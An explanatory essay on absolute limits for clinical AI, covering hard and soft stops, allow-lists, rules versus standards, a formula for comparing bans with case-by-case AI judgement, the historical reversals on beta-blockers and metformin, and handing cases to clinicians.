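# Absolute limits on what clinical AI may recommend

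## What an absolute limit on clinical AI is

Clinical AI is software that uses artificial intelligence to suggest or make decisions about one person's diagnosis, treatment or care. Its users include doctors, nurses and patients. An absolute limit is a rule that forbids or requires a kind of output in every case it covers, and that neither the AI nor its immediate user can set aside. A prescribing system that may never order an opioid, however bad the patient's pain, is under an absolute limit. So is a mental-health chatbot that must give a crisis line number whenever a user talks about suicide.

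Hospitals had prescribing software that blocked certain orders well before language models could discuss a patient's symptoms. Clinical software now does a wider range of things, but much of it is still decision support, which offers suggestions to a clinician who then decides. *Medi-Gemma* (2026) describes one such system, which answers clinicians' questions from a patient's electronic record. A fixed filter scans each draft answer for banned phrases, such as unauthorized dosage instructions, and replaces them with a safety alert before the clinician sees anything.

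Chatbots for patients advise them directly, without a clinician in between. *CareGuardAI* (2026) sets out guardrails for these chatbots, which are components outside the main model that check a reply before the patient reads it. It defines safety violations to include unsafe medical advice, such as making a diagnosis or prescribing medication.

A few systems now issue prescriptions themselves. Nolla Health's app has done so in Utah since October 5, 2026, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The app scans the user's face, scores the acne, weighs the score against the user's medical history, picks a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Each prescription carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it.

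A limit can apply at the level of information, recommendation or action. A chatbot that explains what isotretinoin, a strong oral acne drug, does is giving information. If it tells a particular user that isotretinoin would suit her, it is making a recommendation, which is individualized medical advice. A system that sends the prescription to a pharmacy has acted. Regulators draw similar distinctions in slightly different places. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), a framework from an international forum of device regulators, distinguishes software that informs clinical management, software that drives it, and software that itself treats or diagnoses. According to JD Supra's *IMDRF Releases International Framework*, software that presents treatment options to a clinician only informs, though most people would call some of that output a recommendation. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services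 Act*, a model bill from an American advocacy group, likewise separates displaying information, advising a clinician who keeps the final decision, and "clinical execution". A rule that names a drug but not a level is therefore incomplete. For example, a ban on prescribing isotretinoin leaves open whether an app may suggest that a user ask a dermatologist about it.

### The three features

The first feature is coverage. Someone decides in advance which outputs the rule applies to and writes that down. Utah's AI regulator, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, supervises the Nolla pilot and several others. Its exclusions are written into each company's agreement "rather than left to anyone's judgment in the moment", according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A rule can cover as little as one drug at one dose and still be absolute.

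Second, within that coverage, the details of the case do not outweigh the rule. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule-based guardrail for mental-health chatbots. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled its rules, one of which forbids any numeric target in a conversation about self-harm or disordered eating. If the chatbot tells a user that 1,200 calories a day is too low, the rule blocks the reply, even though the chatbot is arguing against a dangerous target and many clinicians would welcome the reply. Both trainees considered this question and kept the stricter reading.

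The last feature is that the user cannot lift the rule. When a case goes beyond what a Utah pilot permits, the tool has to stop and hand the case to a person, even if the patient offers to accept the risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires a design that "cannot carry on" past that point.

None of this makes a limit permanent. Utah also has an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the office's director to amend the company's protocol in writing after consulting the state's licensing division. The rule's author can therefore change it, but the patient and the software cannot. A limit on software also does not apply to the rest of medicine, so a dermatologist may still order isotretinoin even though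 Nolla's app may not.

### Four things that resemble an absolute limit

Prescribing software often shows a warning that the prescriber can dismiss, known as a soft stop. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, note that a soft stop usually requires only an acknowledgement before the order goes ahead. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, cites an estimate that clinicians override 49 to 96% of drug safety alerts. A warning may do some good at those rates, but it is not an absolute limit because the prescriber can still place the order.

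A hard stop prevents an order, or allows it only if a third party approves, but the literature uses the term loosely. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* reserves it for alerts that prevent an order, and calls an alert soft if the clinician can override it by giving a reason. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* calls an alert hard if the prescriber must respond before moving on, and a click may be enough. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* found the term used for both kinds and separated them into interruptive alerts and restrictive hard stops. Only the restrictive kind is an absolute limit. The same review also describes a stricter measure, restriction of choice, in which the hospital removes an order from the menu altogether.

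Defaults are weaker than any of these. Some North Carolina prescribers had their opioid orders pre-filled with the equivalent of three, five or seven days' supply. A default is only a suggestion if the prescriber can type a different number, even if most people leave it alone.

Heavy penalties in a score are easier to mistake for limits, because the two can behave alike for a long time. Suppose a system estimates the benefit B(a) of each possible treatment a, subtracts a penalty λ if the treatment is on a forbidden list F, and recommends the treatment with the highest score. If λ is 100, a forbidden treatment loses nearly every time. But it wins if the system estimates its benefit at more than 100 points above that of the best permitted alternative, which an overconfident system may well do. An absolute limit removes everything in F before the comparison starts, so no value of B(a) can bring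 a forbidden treatment back. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) applies the same idea to grading. Its rubric scores a model's answer in seven domains and separately flags safety-critical errors. The flag is "non-compensatory", meaning that excellent marks elsewhere cannot cancel it.

Absolute limits are most often confused with contraindications, some of which medicine also calls absolute. A contraindication is a fact about a patient that counts against a treatment. Pregnancy is an absolute contraindication to isotretinoin, and doctors treat it as ruling the drug out because isotretinoin causes severe birth defects. Reduced kidney function is often only a relative contraindication to ibuprofen, so the doctor has to weigh it against the patient's pain and the alternatives. Both are claims about patients that evidence can show to be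 wrong. An absolute limit is a rule about software, which somebody adopts for reasons that may include the software's weaknesses.

Absolute limits on clinical AI don't always match absolute contraindications. Nolla's app may not order isotretinoin for anyone, including a man with severe acne and no contraindication. It also blocks or escalates every pregnant user, although dermatologists commonly use one of the drugs on its list, azelaic acid, in pregnancy. Conversely, a hospital may attach only a dismissible warning to a contraindication that every textbook lists as absolute.

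### Rules with exceptions

An absolute rule can have exceptions, as the guardrail that Lyu and colleagues built shows. When a message signals a crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm, their crisis rule requires the reply to contain 988 or 911, the American crisis and emergency numbers. One of the trainees added an exception for conversations about disordered eating, which do not trigger the rule unless there is also a sign of crisis. The team then used a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to prove that the rule never applies in the excepted cases.

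Such an exception changes which cases the rule covers, but not how strictly it applies to them. "Always do X, except in cases of type E" means the same as "in every case outside E, do X". A rule stops being absolute if an exception lets whoever applies it weigh the case again. Applying "unless the conversation concerns disordered eating" only requires establishing a fact, but a rule that ends with "unless the benefits outweigh the risks" is advice, because applying it requires the judgement the rule was supposed to replace.

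Applying an absolute limit still requires judgement, because somebody has to establish the facts. Under the same crisis rule, a sudden spike in distress counts as a crisis signal if the user is despairing about life, but not if the despair is about a breakup. A language model classifies the despair, and it answers fifteen of the sixteen factual questions on which the rules depend. The limit is absolute once those questions are answered, but it can be no more reliable than the answers.

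### Five forms

Most people think first of a recommendation that the AI must never make. The safety policies in *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models* (Corbeil, Kim and colleagues, 2025) prohibit models that talk to patients from suggesting dosages, delivering definitive diagnoses or issuing prescriptions. Utah has so far excluded controlled substances from every AI prescribing pilot.

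A numerical ceiling allows something up to a set amount. North Carolina's STOP Act caps a first opioid prescription for acute pain at five days' supply, or seven after surgery. In software, a ceiling may instead apply to the severity of the patient's condition. Nolla's app, for example, may not treat anyone whose acne scores above 3.5 on a standard severity scale. A ceiling can also limit how often a drug is taken, as in a rule that arthritis patients take methotrexate once a week and never daily. Hospitals built the North Carolina cap into their systems as anything from a passive reminder to a pre-filled default, so the software often only nudged prescribers toward a limit that was absolute in law.

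An allow-list names the only things a system may recommend, as Utah's list of eight topical drugs does for Nolla. It bans everything else, including things nobody foresaw, so it blocks new drugs and drug names the model has invented, which a list of banned drugs would let through.

Some limits, such as the crisis-line rule, require a chatbot to say something. Corbeil and colleagues' policies also require disclaimers about a model's limitations and a reminder that the patient needs a professional evaluation. Unlike a prohibition, a chatbot breaks this kind of limit by leaving something out, even if every word of its reply is correct.

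Finally, a rule may reserve a decision for a human. In Utah's refill pilots, the AI may renew a prescription, but only a licensed physician may write a new one or change the dose or frequency. Illinois restricts the use of AI in therapeutic decision-making, as Yoo, Razmazma and colleagues describe in *The New Regulatory Reality for AI in Healthcare*. These rules govern only who makes the decision, so a physician may choose the same dose that the AI would have chosen.

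### Hard cases

Feldman and colleagues' definition of a hard stop allows an order to continue if the user first takes some significant step, such as consulting a pharmacist. Whether such a block is an absolute limit on the prescriber depends on who can lift it. If the pharmacist has to release the order, neither the software nor the prescriber can get past the block, so it is an absolute limit on both. It is weaker than removing the order from the menu, because the pharmacist may still release the order based on the details of the case. If the prescriber only has to tick a box stating that the consultation took place, the prescriber can lift the block, which makes it a soft stop that takes more steps to override.

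Lyu and colleagues allow a chatbot to name a drug but not its dose, putting the boundary "at instruction, not mention". A reply may explain what sertraline is for but not how much to take, even if it repeats the figure printed on the packet. The ban on giving doses is absolute but narrow and, oddly, does not cover a dose in a reply that names no medication.

A system that gives a clinician advice it must withhold from the patient is harder to classify. Google has tested one that interviews patients but leaves all individualized advice to a supervising physician. Such a limit can still be absolute, even though the same sentence is allowed for one reader and forbidden for another, if the rule specifies both content and audience, as in "the AI may not give a patient a diagnosis". US regulation also distinguishes between audiences. Software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical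 device if it meets several criteria. One of them, described in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the clinician can review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it. The CITI Program, a training provider, calls support for patients and caregivers "generally device territory".

A limit of this kind is absolute only if the system can verify who is reading. If a patient can unlock the clinician's version by typing "I am a doctor", the user can lift the rule, so it lacks the third feature.

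### Errors of commission and omission

Clinical AI can do harm by recommending something that should not be done, an error of commission, or by failing to recommend something that should be done, an error of omission. The rubric by Jiang and colleagues distinguishes the two. Under harm avoidance, it gives the lowest score, 1 out of 5, to an answer that recommends a directly contraindicated treatment, and a 2 to an answer that omits an essential safety caveat. It also gives a 1 to a model that misses an obvious, time-critical emergency, so it does not always treat omission as the lesser fault.

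Forbidden recommendations, ceilings and allow-lists guard against errors of commission, while required content guards against errors of omission. Reserving a decision for a human can guard against either, provided the human is available and pays attention. But a prohibition can also cause omissions when it withholds something the patient needed. The definition of a safety violation in *CareGuardAI* would not include such a case, because it covers what a reply contains. For a Nolla user with severe acne, the ban on isotretinoin may prevent a wrong prescription, but it may also withhold the right one. Whether that user ends up worse off depends on what happens after the block, particularly whether the case reaches a physician.

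## Arguments for and against forbidding a recommendation outright

Whoever writes a ban like the one on isotretinoin accepts in advance that protecting some patients from an unsuitable drug will stop the AI from recommending it to others for whom it is the right choice. The alternative is to let the AI weigh each case, treating the danger to the patient as one consideration among others.

The usual argument for a ban has four premises. First, some harms are so grave and permanent that they call for special protection. Second, the AI cannot reliably recognise cases in which a normally forbidden recommendation would be right. Third, a single flaw in the AI repeats across thousands of patients. Fourth, people can test a fixed rule in advance and hold someone responsible for it. All four are open to serious objections, and the argument depends most on the second.

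### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long faced the same choice. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, fixes in advance what people must do, while a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves the details open until someone judges a particular drive. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the answers beforehand, but standards cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for courts judging them later. People also tend to follow a rule more closely when they can cheaply find out what it requires.

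A rule has to be worked out only once, while a standard requires judgement each time someone applies it, so rules suit questions that come up constantly, as many do in prescribing. Clinical AI weakens part of this argument, because a language model can weigh an individual case in seconds for very little money. Bad decisions are still as harmful as before, so the case for a rule now has to rest mainly on the AI's mistakes. A rule also still lets doctors and patients know beforehand what the software will not do.

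Kaplow also distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. "Never recommend this drug to anyone with kidney disease" is a simple rule, and it will probably cover some patients it shouldn't. A rule that sets out five levels of kidney function and what to do at each is complex, but it is still a rule, because its content is settled before any patient arrives. Much of what people dislike about absolute limits is their crudeness, which more detail can reduce, but added detail cannot provide for a case that nobody foresaw.

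### Grave and irreversible harm

No later treatment undoes the birth defects that isotretinoin can cause. A cream that irritates the skin is a different kind of mistake, since the patient notices and stops using it. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that developers should need stronger evidence for an action the more immediate and irreversible it is. (Reinforcement learning trains software by rewarding it for good outcomes.) Zhao also explains why a limit on average harm may protect patients too little. A common method looks for the treatment policy with the greatest expected benefit whose expected harm stays under a set level d:

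maximise E[benefit], subject to E[harm] ≤ d

Suppose a death counts as 100 and the limit on average harm, d, is 0.1. Software that harms nobody in 999 cases and kills the thousandth patient has an average harm of 0.1, so it stays within the limit. Zhao suggests that where a rare violation is severe, clinical systems may need guardrails on particular actions and clinicians with authority over them.

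One objection to forbidding a recommendation outright is that the severity of a possible harm justifies only a heavy penalty in the software's scoring, which still lets it accept the risk when the alternative is worse. Oncologists reason this way when they give potentially fatal drugs to patients who would probably die of cancer without them. Withholding a treatment can also have permanent effects, so either choice may lead to grave and irreversible harm.

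Moral philosophers have argued over whether moral rules can be absolute. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce better results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains that absolutists give moral norms absolute force, not just great weight, even if disaster follows. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, described norms that strip otherwise good reasons of their force. Under an absolute limit, the benefits of a forbidden treatment likewise no longer count as reasons to recommend it.

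Threshold deontologists take a more moderate view, in which a norm holds until the consequences of keeping it become too bad. Rawling's *Deontology* defines a threshold constraint as a ban on a kind of act that holds only up to some threshold. Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) sets out the legal philosopher Michael Moore's version, in which nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but the torture becomes permissible, and perhaps required, if enough people are at risk. Some philosophers set the same threshold for every wrong, while others raise it with the seriousness of the act, so that stepping on a snail takes less justification than stepping on a baby.

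Critics find the thresholds arbitrary and see no reason to set one at a thousand lives rather than nine hundred. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, describes Alexander's worry that they are ad hoc additions made to rescue the theory from counterexamples. Alexander also pointed out the odd result that, if the number of people at risk is one short of the threshold, it may be permissible to pull one more person into danger, because it then becomes permissible to kill an innocent person to save everyone else.

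Clinical cut-offs have milder versions of both problems. American labelling rules out metformin, a common diabetes drug, for patients whose estimated kidney filtration rate is below 30. A patient at 29 differs little from one at 31, and a doctor who wants to prescribe the drug can repeat the blood test in the hope of a higher result. Opioid dose thresholds raise the same difficulty. But a regulator can answer it more easily than a philosopher can, because the number is partly a convention and much of its value comes from everyone using the same one.

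The philosophical debate applies only partly to prescribing. Its central cases involve harming one person to benefit others, such as a surgeon killing a healthy patient to transplant the organs into five dying ones. In prescribing, the same patient usually bears the risk and receives the benefit, and can consent to both. An absolute moral ban on imposing any risk of grave harm would forbid most of medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deontologists have only recently begun to ask how their constraints apply when nobody knows whether an act will violate them. Few limits on clinical AI can therefore rest on the claim that the forbidden recommendation is wrong in itself.

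A defender of limits can accept that exceptions exist and still deny that the software should decide when it has met one. Even a threshold deontologist, who would break a rule to save a thousand lives, has to recognise such a case when it comes, and an agent that often mistakes ordinary cases for emergencies will do terrible things in good faith. On this view, the gravity of the harm makes each mistake worse, and the case for a ban depends on how often the AI makes such mistakes.

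### Recognising true exceptions

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinical judgement with statistical prediction in the 1950s, asked when a person should override a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and someone then learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no term for broken legs, because they are too rare to matter in most predictions, but any sensible person would override it because of the injury alone.

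Many critics of absolute limits think exceptions are common in medicine, because patients arrive with combinations of illnesses, drugs and circumstances that no rule-writer listed. Meehl quoted a more radical view from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who denied that group figures apply to individuals at all. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, Allport argued, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Few doctors would go that far, because clinical trial results are also group figures, and doctors would have little basis for prescribing anything without them.

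Paul Meehl thought that people should seldom override a statistical formula, but he accepted some exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the movies tonight, someone who knows he has just broken his leg should override it. Anyone can check a broken leg, and its effect is nearly certain. Most reasons for an override are weaker, such as an impression that this patient is somehow different. Meehl later concluded, with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. An absolute limit goes further than Meehl did, because it blocks a recommendation even when the exception is genuine. Its defenders justify this by predicting that an AI, like the clinicians, would claim far too many exceptions.

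Zhao warns that software trained on medical records may recommend rare actions where the records support them least. Doctors seldom give a drug to patients for whom it is contraindicated, so the records contain few examples, and those patients were probably unusual. If thirty such patients received a drug and did well, the software may classify the drug as safe, even though the doctors chose those thirty because of something they saw at the bedside and never wrote down.

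Chatbots have a related weakness. Goodman and Morgan (2026) observe in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that AI does very well on medical exams and hard diagnostic puzzles but is much worse at knowing when to ask for help or admit uncertainty. A patient's first message often leaves out facts needed to answer it, which an exam question would normally include.

Heiner's *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* gives a general economic account of why a fallible agent might do better with fewer options. On this account, the agent should allow itself an action only if the expected gain from taking it in the right circumstances exceeds the expected loss from taking it in the wrong ones. This rules out some actions that would help on rare occasions. But an agent that cannot recognize those occasions cannot break a rule only when doing so would help. This answers an old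 complaint, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia, that people who follow rules for the sake of good results are blind and irrational to keep a rule when breaking it would do more good.

Rule-writers can reduce the problem by writing known exceptions into the rule. Some philosophers treat moral norms this way, reading "do not murder innocents" as shorthand for a much longer norm that spells out every exception. Many others find the approach ad hoc, because the exceptions seem to appear only after someone has thought of an awkward case. That fault is tolerable in software because rule-writers can add an exception once a case has exposed a gap, although the patient in that case still goes without the treatment.

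A stronger objection is that the premise may hold only for weak models. Goodman and Morgan wrote in January 2026, and models have improved quickly since. They themselves think developers can train AI to be more cautious, though companies may lack an incentive to do so without pressure from regulators. If a model learns to recognise exceptions as well as the doctors who would otherwise handle them, a ban based on its inability to recognise them loses its justification.

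Defenders can reply that developers should measure how often the AI recommends the forbidden treatment to patients who should not have it, rather than its general ability. Developers can find that out only by testing the AI on such patients or realistic simulations of them. Defenders can also point out that some dangers depend on facts the AI does not have. A chatbot cannot allow for a pregnancy that the user has not mentioned or does not yet know about. A better model will ask better questions, but it still cannot examine the user or run a test. The objection succeeds if the danger came from the model's poor reasoning, but it is much less persuasive if the model lacked the necessary information.

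### The comparison as a formula

Five quantities are enough to compare a ban with case-by-case judgement by the AI:

- e is the share of covered cases that are true exceptions.
- f is the rate at which the AI wrongly recommends the treatment in the other cases.
- m is the rate at which the AI misses true exceptions.
- H is the harm of a wrong recommendation.
- B is the benefit lost when a patient who is a true exception does not get the treatment.

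Under a ban, every exception loses its benefit, so the average loss per covered case is eB. Under case-by-case judgement there are two sources of loss. The AI harms some ordinary patients, at an average cost of (1 − e)fH, and it misses some exceptions, at an average cost of emB. The ban is better when its loss is the smaller one, which simplifies to:

(1 − e)fH > e(1 − m)B

The left side is the harm that the ban prevents, and the right side is the benefit that it blocks.

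As an illustration, suppose 2% of covered cases are exceptions, the AI misses 20% of those, and a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as a blocked exception, with H = 100 and B = 10. If the AI wrongly recommends the treatment in 1% of ordinary cases, the ban prevents an average of 0.98 units of harm per covered case and blocks 0.16 units of benefit, so its net effect is clearly positive. If the error rate is 0.1%, the ban prevents only 0.098 units of harm and still blocks 0.16 units of benefit, so its net effect is negative.

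In 100,000 covered cases, the less accurate AI would help 1,600 exceptional patients and harm 980 ordinary ones. The more accurate AI would help the same 1,600 and harm 98. Someone who believes that no number of patients helped can excuse 98 avoidable injuries will reject this comparison, and the formula is no argument against that belief.

With these numbers, the two policies break even when f is about 0.163%, or one wrong recommendation in roughly 610 ordinary cases. The break-even rate depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one number and keeps the rest the same.

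| Assumption | Error rate above which a ban wins |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.163% |
| 10% of cases are exceptions | 0.889% |
| 0.1% of cases are exceptions | 0.008% |
| The AI misses 80% of exceptions | 0.041% |
| A wrong recommendation does ten times the harm (H = 1,000) | 0.016% |
| A blocked exception is as bad as a wrong recommendation (B = 100) | 1.63% |

When exceptions are very rare, case-by-case judgement is hard to justify even with an excellent model. When a ban would harm the patients who need the forbidden recommendation as much as it would protect others, even a mediocre model may be enough to justify case-by-case judgement. Arguments about whether to ban a recommendation are therefore often disagreements about how common exceptions are or how the harms compare (e or B), even when both sides talk about how good the AI is.

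The formula treats f and m as separate, but a developer can usually trade one for the other. A more cautious model makes fewer wrong recommendations and misses more exceptions. A ban is the most cautious setting possible, with f at zero and m at 100%. To beat it, a model needs some setting at which it recommends the treatment far more often in true exceptions than in ordinary cases. Rearranging the formula gives the size of the gap:

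(1 − m)/f > (1 − e)H/(eB)

With the starting values, the right side is 490, so the model has to be at least 490 times as likely to recommend the treatment to a patient who should have it as to one who should not. The ratio is 800 for the model with a 0.1% error rate and only 80 for the one with a 1% error rate. Doctors would have to meet the same threshold, and it is far from obvious that they always do.

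### One flaw, thousands of patients

A flawed model makes the same mistake with every patient who fits the pattern, in every clinic that uses it, while doctors' mistakes vary from one doctor to another. The US Food and Drug Administration (2016) counted about 14.4 million patients who received metformin from US retail pharmacies in 2014. If one model had advised all of them, a flaw affecting one patient in a thousand would have affected about 14,400 people.

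Large numbers alone do not favour a ban, because they multiply the benefit it blocks as much as the harm it prevents. Repetition matters more because nobody knows the error rate, f, exactly. Suppose tests put f at 0.1%, where case-by-case judgement is better than a ban, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the tests missed something and the true rate is 1%. The expected rate is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1%, or 0.19%, which is above the break-even rate of 0.163%, so the ban is again the better choice. Tests can easily miss something. Zhao notes that a treatment policy validated in one hospital may fail in another that documents or staffs its care differently.

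A large group of doctors might have the same average error rate as a single AI model, but different doctors would have different faults, and a colleague with other habits might notice that one doctor's patients were doing badly. If every clinic uses the same model, they all share its faults, and there may be nobody left to compare it with. However, a developer who finds a fault can correct it everywhere at once, which no one can do for ten thousand doctors.

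The more serious objection is that a clinical AI would apply a mistaken ban as consistently as it would repeat a mistaken recommendation. Some contraindications that once seemed secure were later withdrawn or narrowed, and two of them show how an out-of-date ban can harm patients.

### Contraindications that medicine reversed

Beta-blockers slow the heart and reduce the force of its contractions. In heart failure the heart already pumps too weakly, so textbooks ruled the drugs out. Lorenz and Ravens (2025) write in *Finn Waagstein and the paradigm shift in the treatment of heart failure* that a medical student in the 1960s who proposed beta-blockers for heart failure would have failed the pharmacology exam.

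One night in 1972, Finn Waagstein, a young cardiologist in Gothenburg, was treating a patient with severe heart disease whose lungs were filling with fluid and whose heart was beating 120 times a minute. Oxygen, morphine and diuretics had failed. Waagstein gave repeated small doses of a beta-blocker. The heart rate fell to 70, and the fluid in the lungs began to clear within minutes. His seniors had already accused him of risking lives by giving beta-blockers to heart attack patients, and around this time they moved him off the coronary care unit.

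His group then treated seven patients with advanced chronic heart failure for an average of 5.4 months, and all seven improved. Other cardiologists called the team insane and irresponsible. Sceptics said the patients might have recovered anyway, so the team ran a small study in which they stopped the drug and restarted it. Symptoms worsened when the drug was stopped and improved again after it was restarted. Waagstein still took almost twenty years to complete a trial large enough to show that the beta-blocker metoprolol prevented deterioration in one form of heart failure.

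Beta-blockers remained contraindicated in heart failure until the late 1990s, according to *Landmark clinical trials shaping contemporary guideline-directed medical therapy for heart failure*. The same review reports that four of them reduce deaths by 30 to 35% among patients whose heart pumps out 40% or less of the blood in its main chamber at each beat. Masarone, Martucci and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of β-Blockers in Heart Failure with Reduced Ejection Fraction*, found that doctors still underuse the drugs, partly because they wrongly think certain other illnesses are absolute contraindications.

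The drugs could have helped a large share of the patients covered by an absolute limit set in 1972, but the limit would have looked well justified at the time. Its drafters would have put e, the share of true exceptions, close to zero, and with that value the formula would have favored keeping the ban. The formula does not protect against this kind of error because its inputs come from the same beliefs as the ban.

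Metformin's history resembles a software rule more closely because the restriction depended on a number. The FDA approved the drug in 1995 with a contraindication for some patients with kidney disease, for fear of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The Medical Letter gives the old cut-offs as a blood creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dL for women and 1.5 for men. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle, so it is a poor guide to kidney function in some people. A young, muscular patient could exceed the cut-off with reasonably healthy kidneys.

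Two groups of doctors petitioned the FDA to reconsider its restriction on metformin, one in October 2012 and the other in April 2013. In April 2016 the agency concluded that patients with mildly reduced kidney function, and some with moderately reduced function, could take the drug safely. It also changed the measure of kidney function from creatinine alone to the estimated filtration rate, which accounts for age and sex, among other factors. One of the petitioners, Silvio Inzucchi of Yale, expected the change to make between 780,000 and 1.6 million more Americans eligible, according to diaTribe's *Metformin is Safe for Over 1 Million More People*. The oldest safety study the FDA relied on dates from 2002, more than a decade before its decision.

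Both reversals left limits on doctors' judgement. The FDA still rules out metformin below a filtration rate of 30 and advises against starting it between 30 and 45. It asks doctors to weigh benefits against risks only for patients already taking the drug whose rate falls below 45. Waagstein always insisted on raising the dose of beta-blockers slowly, and as late as 2012, European guidelines for heart attacks reserved the intravenous form for patients with no signs of heart failure. Plausible reasoning at the bedside has also misled doctors. Drugs that strengthen the heartbeat seemed a natural treatment for a weak heart, but several proved harmful in the long run. A defender of absolute limits can fairly say that an outdated ban should be replaced with a better one, and that whoever sets a limit can also set a date for reviewing it.

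The source of evidence for revising a limit is less clear. Waagstein got his evidence on beta-blockers by breaking the rule. The FDA noted that doctors were often prescribing metformin off-label to patients with mild to moderate kidney disease. Researchers can learn how such patients fare on a drug only if someone prescribes it to them. As long as the limits apply only to software, doctors can keep making exceptions that produce this evidence. If AI comes to handle most prescribing, doctors will produce much less of it, and formal trials, which can be slow to arrive, will have to replace it. Waagstein struggled to fund his because drug companies feared for the reputation of beta-blockers as a treatment for high blood pressure.

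### Testing a rule and answering for it

The rule "Never recommend metformin if the filtration rate is below 30" depends on one input and forbids one output. Testers can enter values above and below 30, a missing value, and a value in the wrong units, and check whether the software blocks the recommendation when it should. For more complicated rules, they can sometimes use a logical proof, as Lyu and colleagues did for the exceptions to their crisis rule.

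Testers can only sample case-by-case judgement, and confirming a small error rate takes a large sample. If they see no wrong recommendations in n ordinary cases, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that f is below the break-even rate of 0.163%, they would need about 1,840 ordinary cases without an error. Measuring m is harder because exceptions make up only 2% of cases, so a random sample of 1,900 would contain only about 38. The results also become less reliable each time the developer updates the model.

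A written rule also makes it easier to trace responsibility for an injury. Investigators can ask whether the software broke the rule or the rule was wrong, and then identify who built the software or who wrote the rule. This is much harder when a model has weighed dozens of considerations and got the balance wrong. Zhao recommends that developers document who chose a system's objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules are inviolable.

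Testing a prohibition can show whether the software obeys it, but not whether patients do better as a result. An AI that never recommended anything would pass every such test. Prohibitions also don't prevent errors of omission, which made up most of the severe errors in one large test of language models.

Uneven accountability also gives the people who set limits a reason to ban too much. A patient harmed by a wrong prescription has the prescription as evidence, so they will hear from that patient's lawyer. They will probably never hear from a patient who would have benefited from a drug that the software could not mention, because that patient may never find out that the drug existed.

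Defenders can answer that this is a reason not to rely on prohibitions alone. Rules that require certain content can prevent some omissions. A developer can also log every blocked recommendation and follow up a sample of the patients affected, so that e and B are estimated from data rather than guessed. That work costs money and will sometimes embarrass whoever wrote the limit. Without it, the developer can't distinguish a ban that withholds good care from one that prevents harm, because both pass their tests.

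### Handing the case to a person

So far the choice has been between a ban and the AI's own judgement. A third option is for the AI to make no recommendation and pass the case to a clinician, at the cost of some delay. Call the average cost of a handover D, which includes the patient's wait and the clinician's time. Assume, generously, that the clinician always decides correctly. The average loss per covered case, with the same illustrative numbers as before, is then:

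| Policy | AI error rate of 1% | AI error rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, with no handover | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The AI judges each case | 1.02 | 0.138 |
| A clinician judges every covered case | D | D |

Handing every case to a clinician is better than a simple ban only if D, the loss from each handover, is below 0.20, which is one-fiftieth of the loss from a single blocked exception. The threshold is low because 98 of every 100 handovers concern patients who should not have the treatment. It is even lower if the clinician also makes mistakes.

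The AI could instead hand over to a clinician only the cases that look like possible exceptions. Suppose it hands over 10% of cases, including 90% of the true exceptions, and gives no recommendation in the rest. If each handover counts as a loss of 1 unit, the average loss is 0.10 from handovers plus 0.02 from missed exceptions. The total of 0.12 is lower than for either a ban or the AI's own judgement, even at the better error rate. The AI's task is easier here than when it decides alone, because most of the cases it flags can be false alarms, which take some of a clinician's time but do not harm the patient.

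The AI still has to flag the right cases, and Goodman and Morgan doubt that current systems can. They compare the supervising doctor to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. A fixed trigger like the one in Utah's pilots does not depend on the AI detecting anything unusual, but it again sends doctors many ordinary cases. A system might therefore reserve the fixed trigger for the gravest harms and let the AI choose which other cases to pass on.

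Goodman and Morgan count handovers among the most dangerous moments in health care, because information goes missing when one party takes over from another. They want research on how much an AI should tell the doctor who takes over. A brief summary may leave out the fact that made the case exceptional, while a long one may make that fact easy to miss.

The harm from delay also varies greatly between conditions. Someone with acne can usually wait a few days for a dermatologist. Delay was more serious in a trial of a hard stop on warfarin, a blood thinner, which the researchers ended early after some patients waited too long for drugs they needed. Waagstein's patient, whose lungs were filling with fluid in the middle of the night, could not have waited until morning for someone with the authority to release the drug.

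## Writing a limit as a rule that can be checked

A limit usually begins as a worry, such as "patients keep taking this drug too often", which is too vague for software to apply. Turning it into a rule takes six steps: naming the harm, listing the facts that trigger the rule, writing the exceptions, deciding what happens when a fact is missing, deciding what the system does when the rule fires, and testing the rule.

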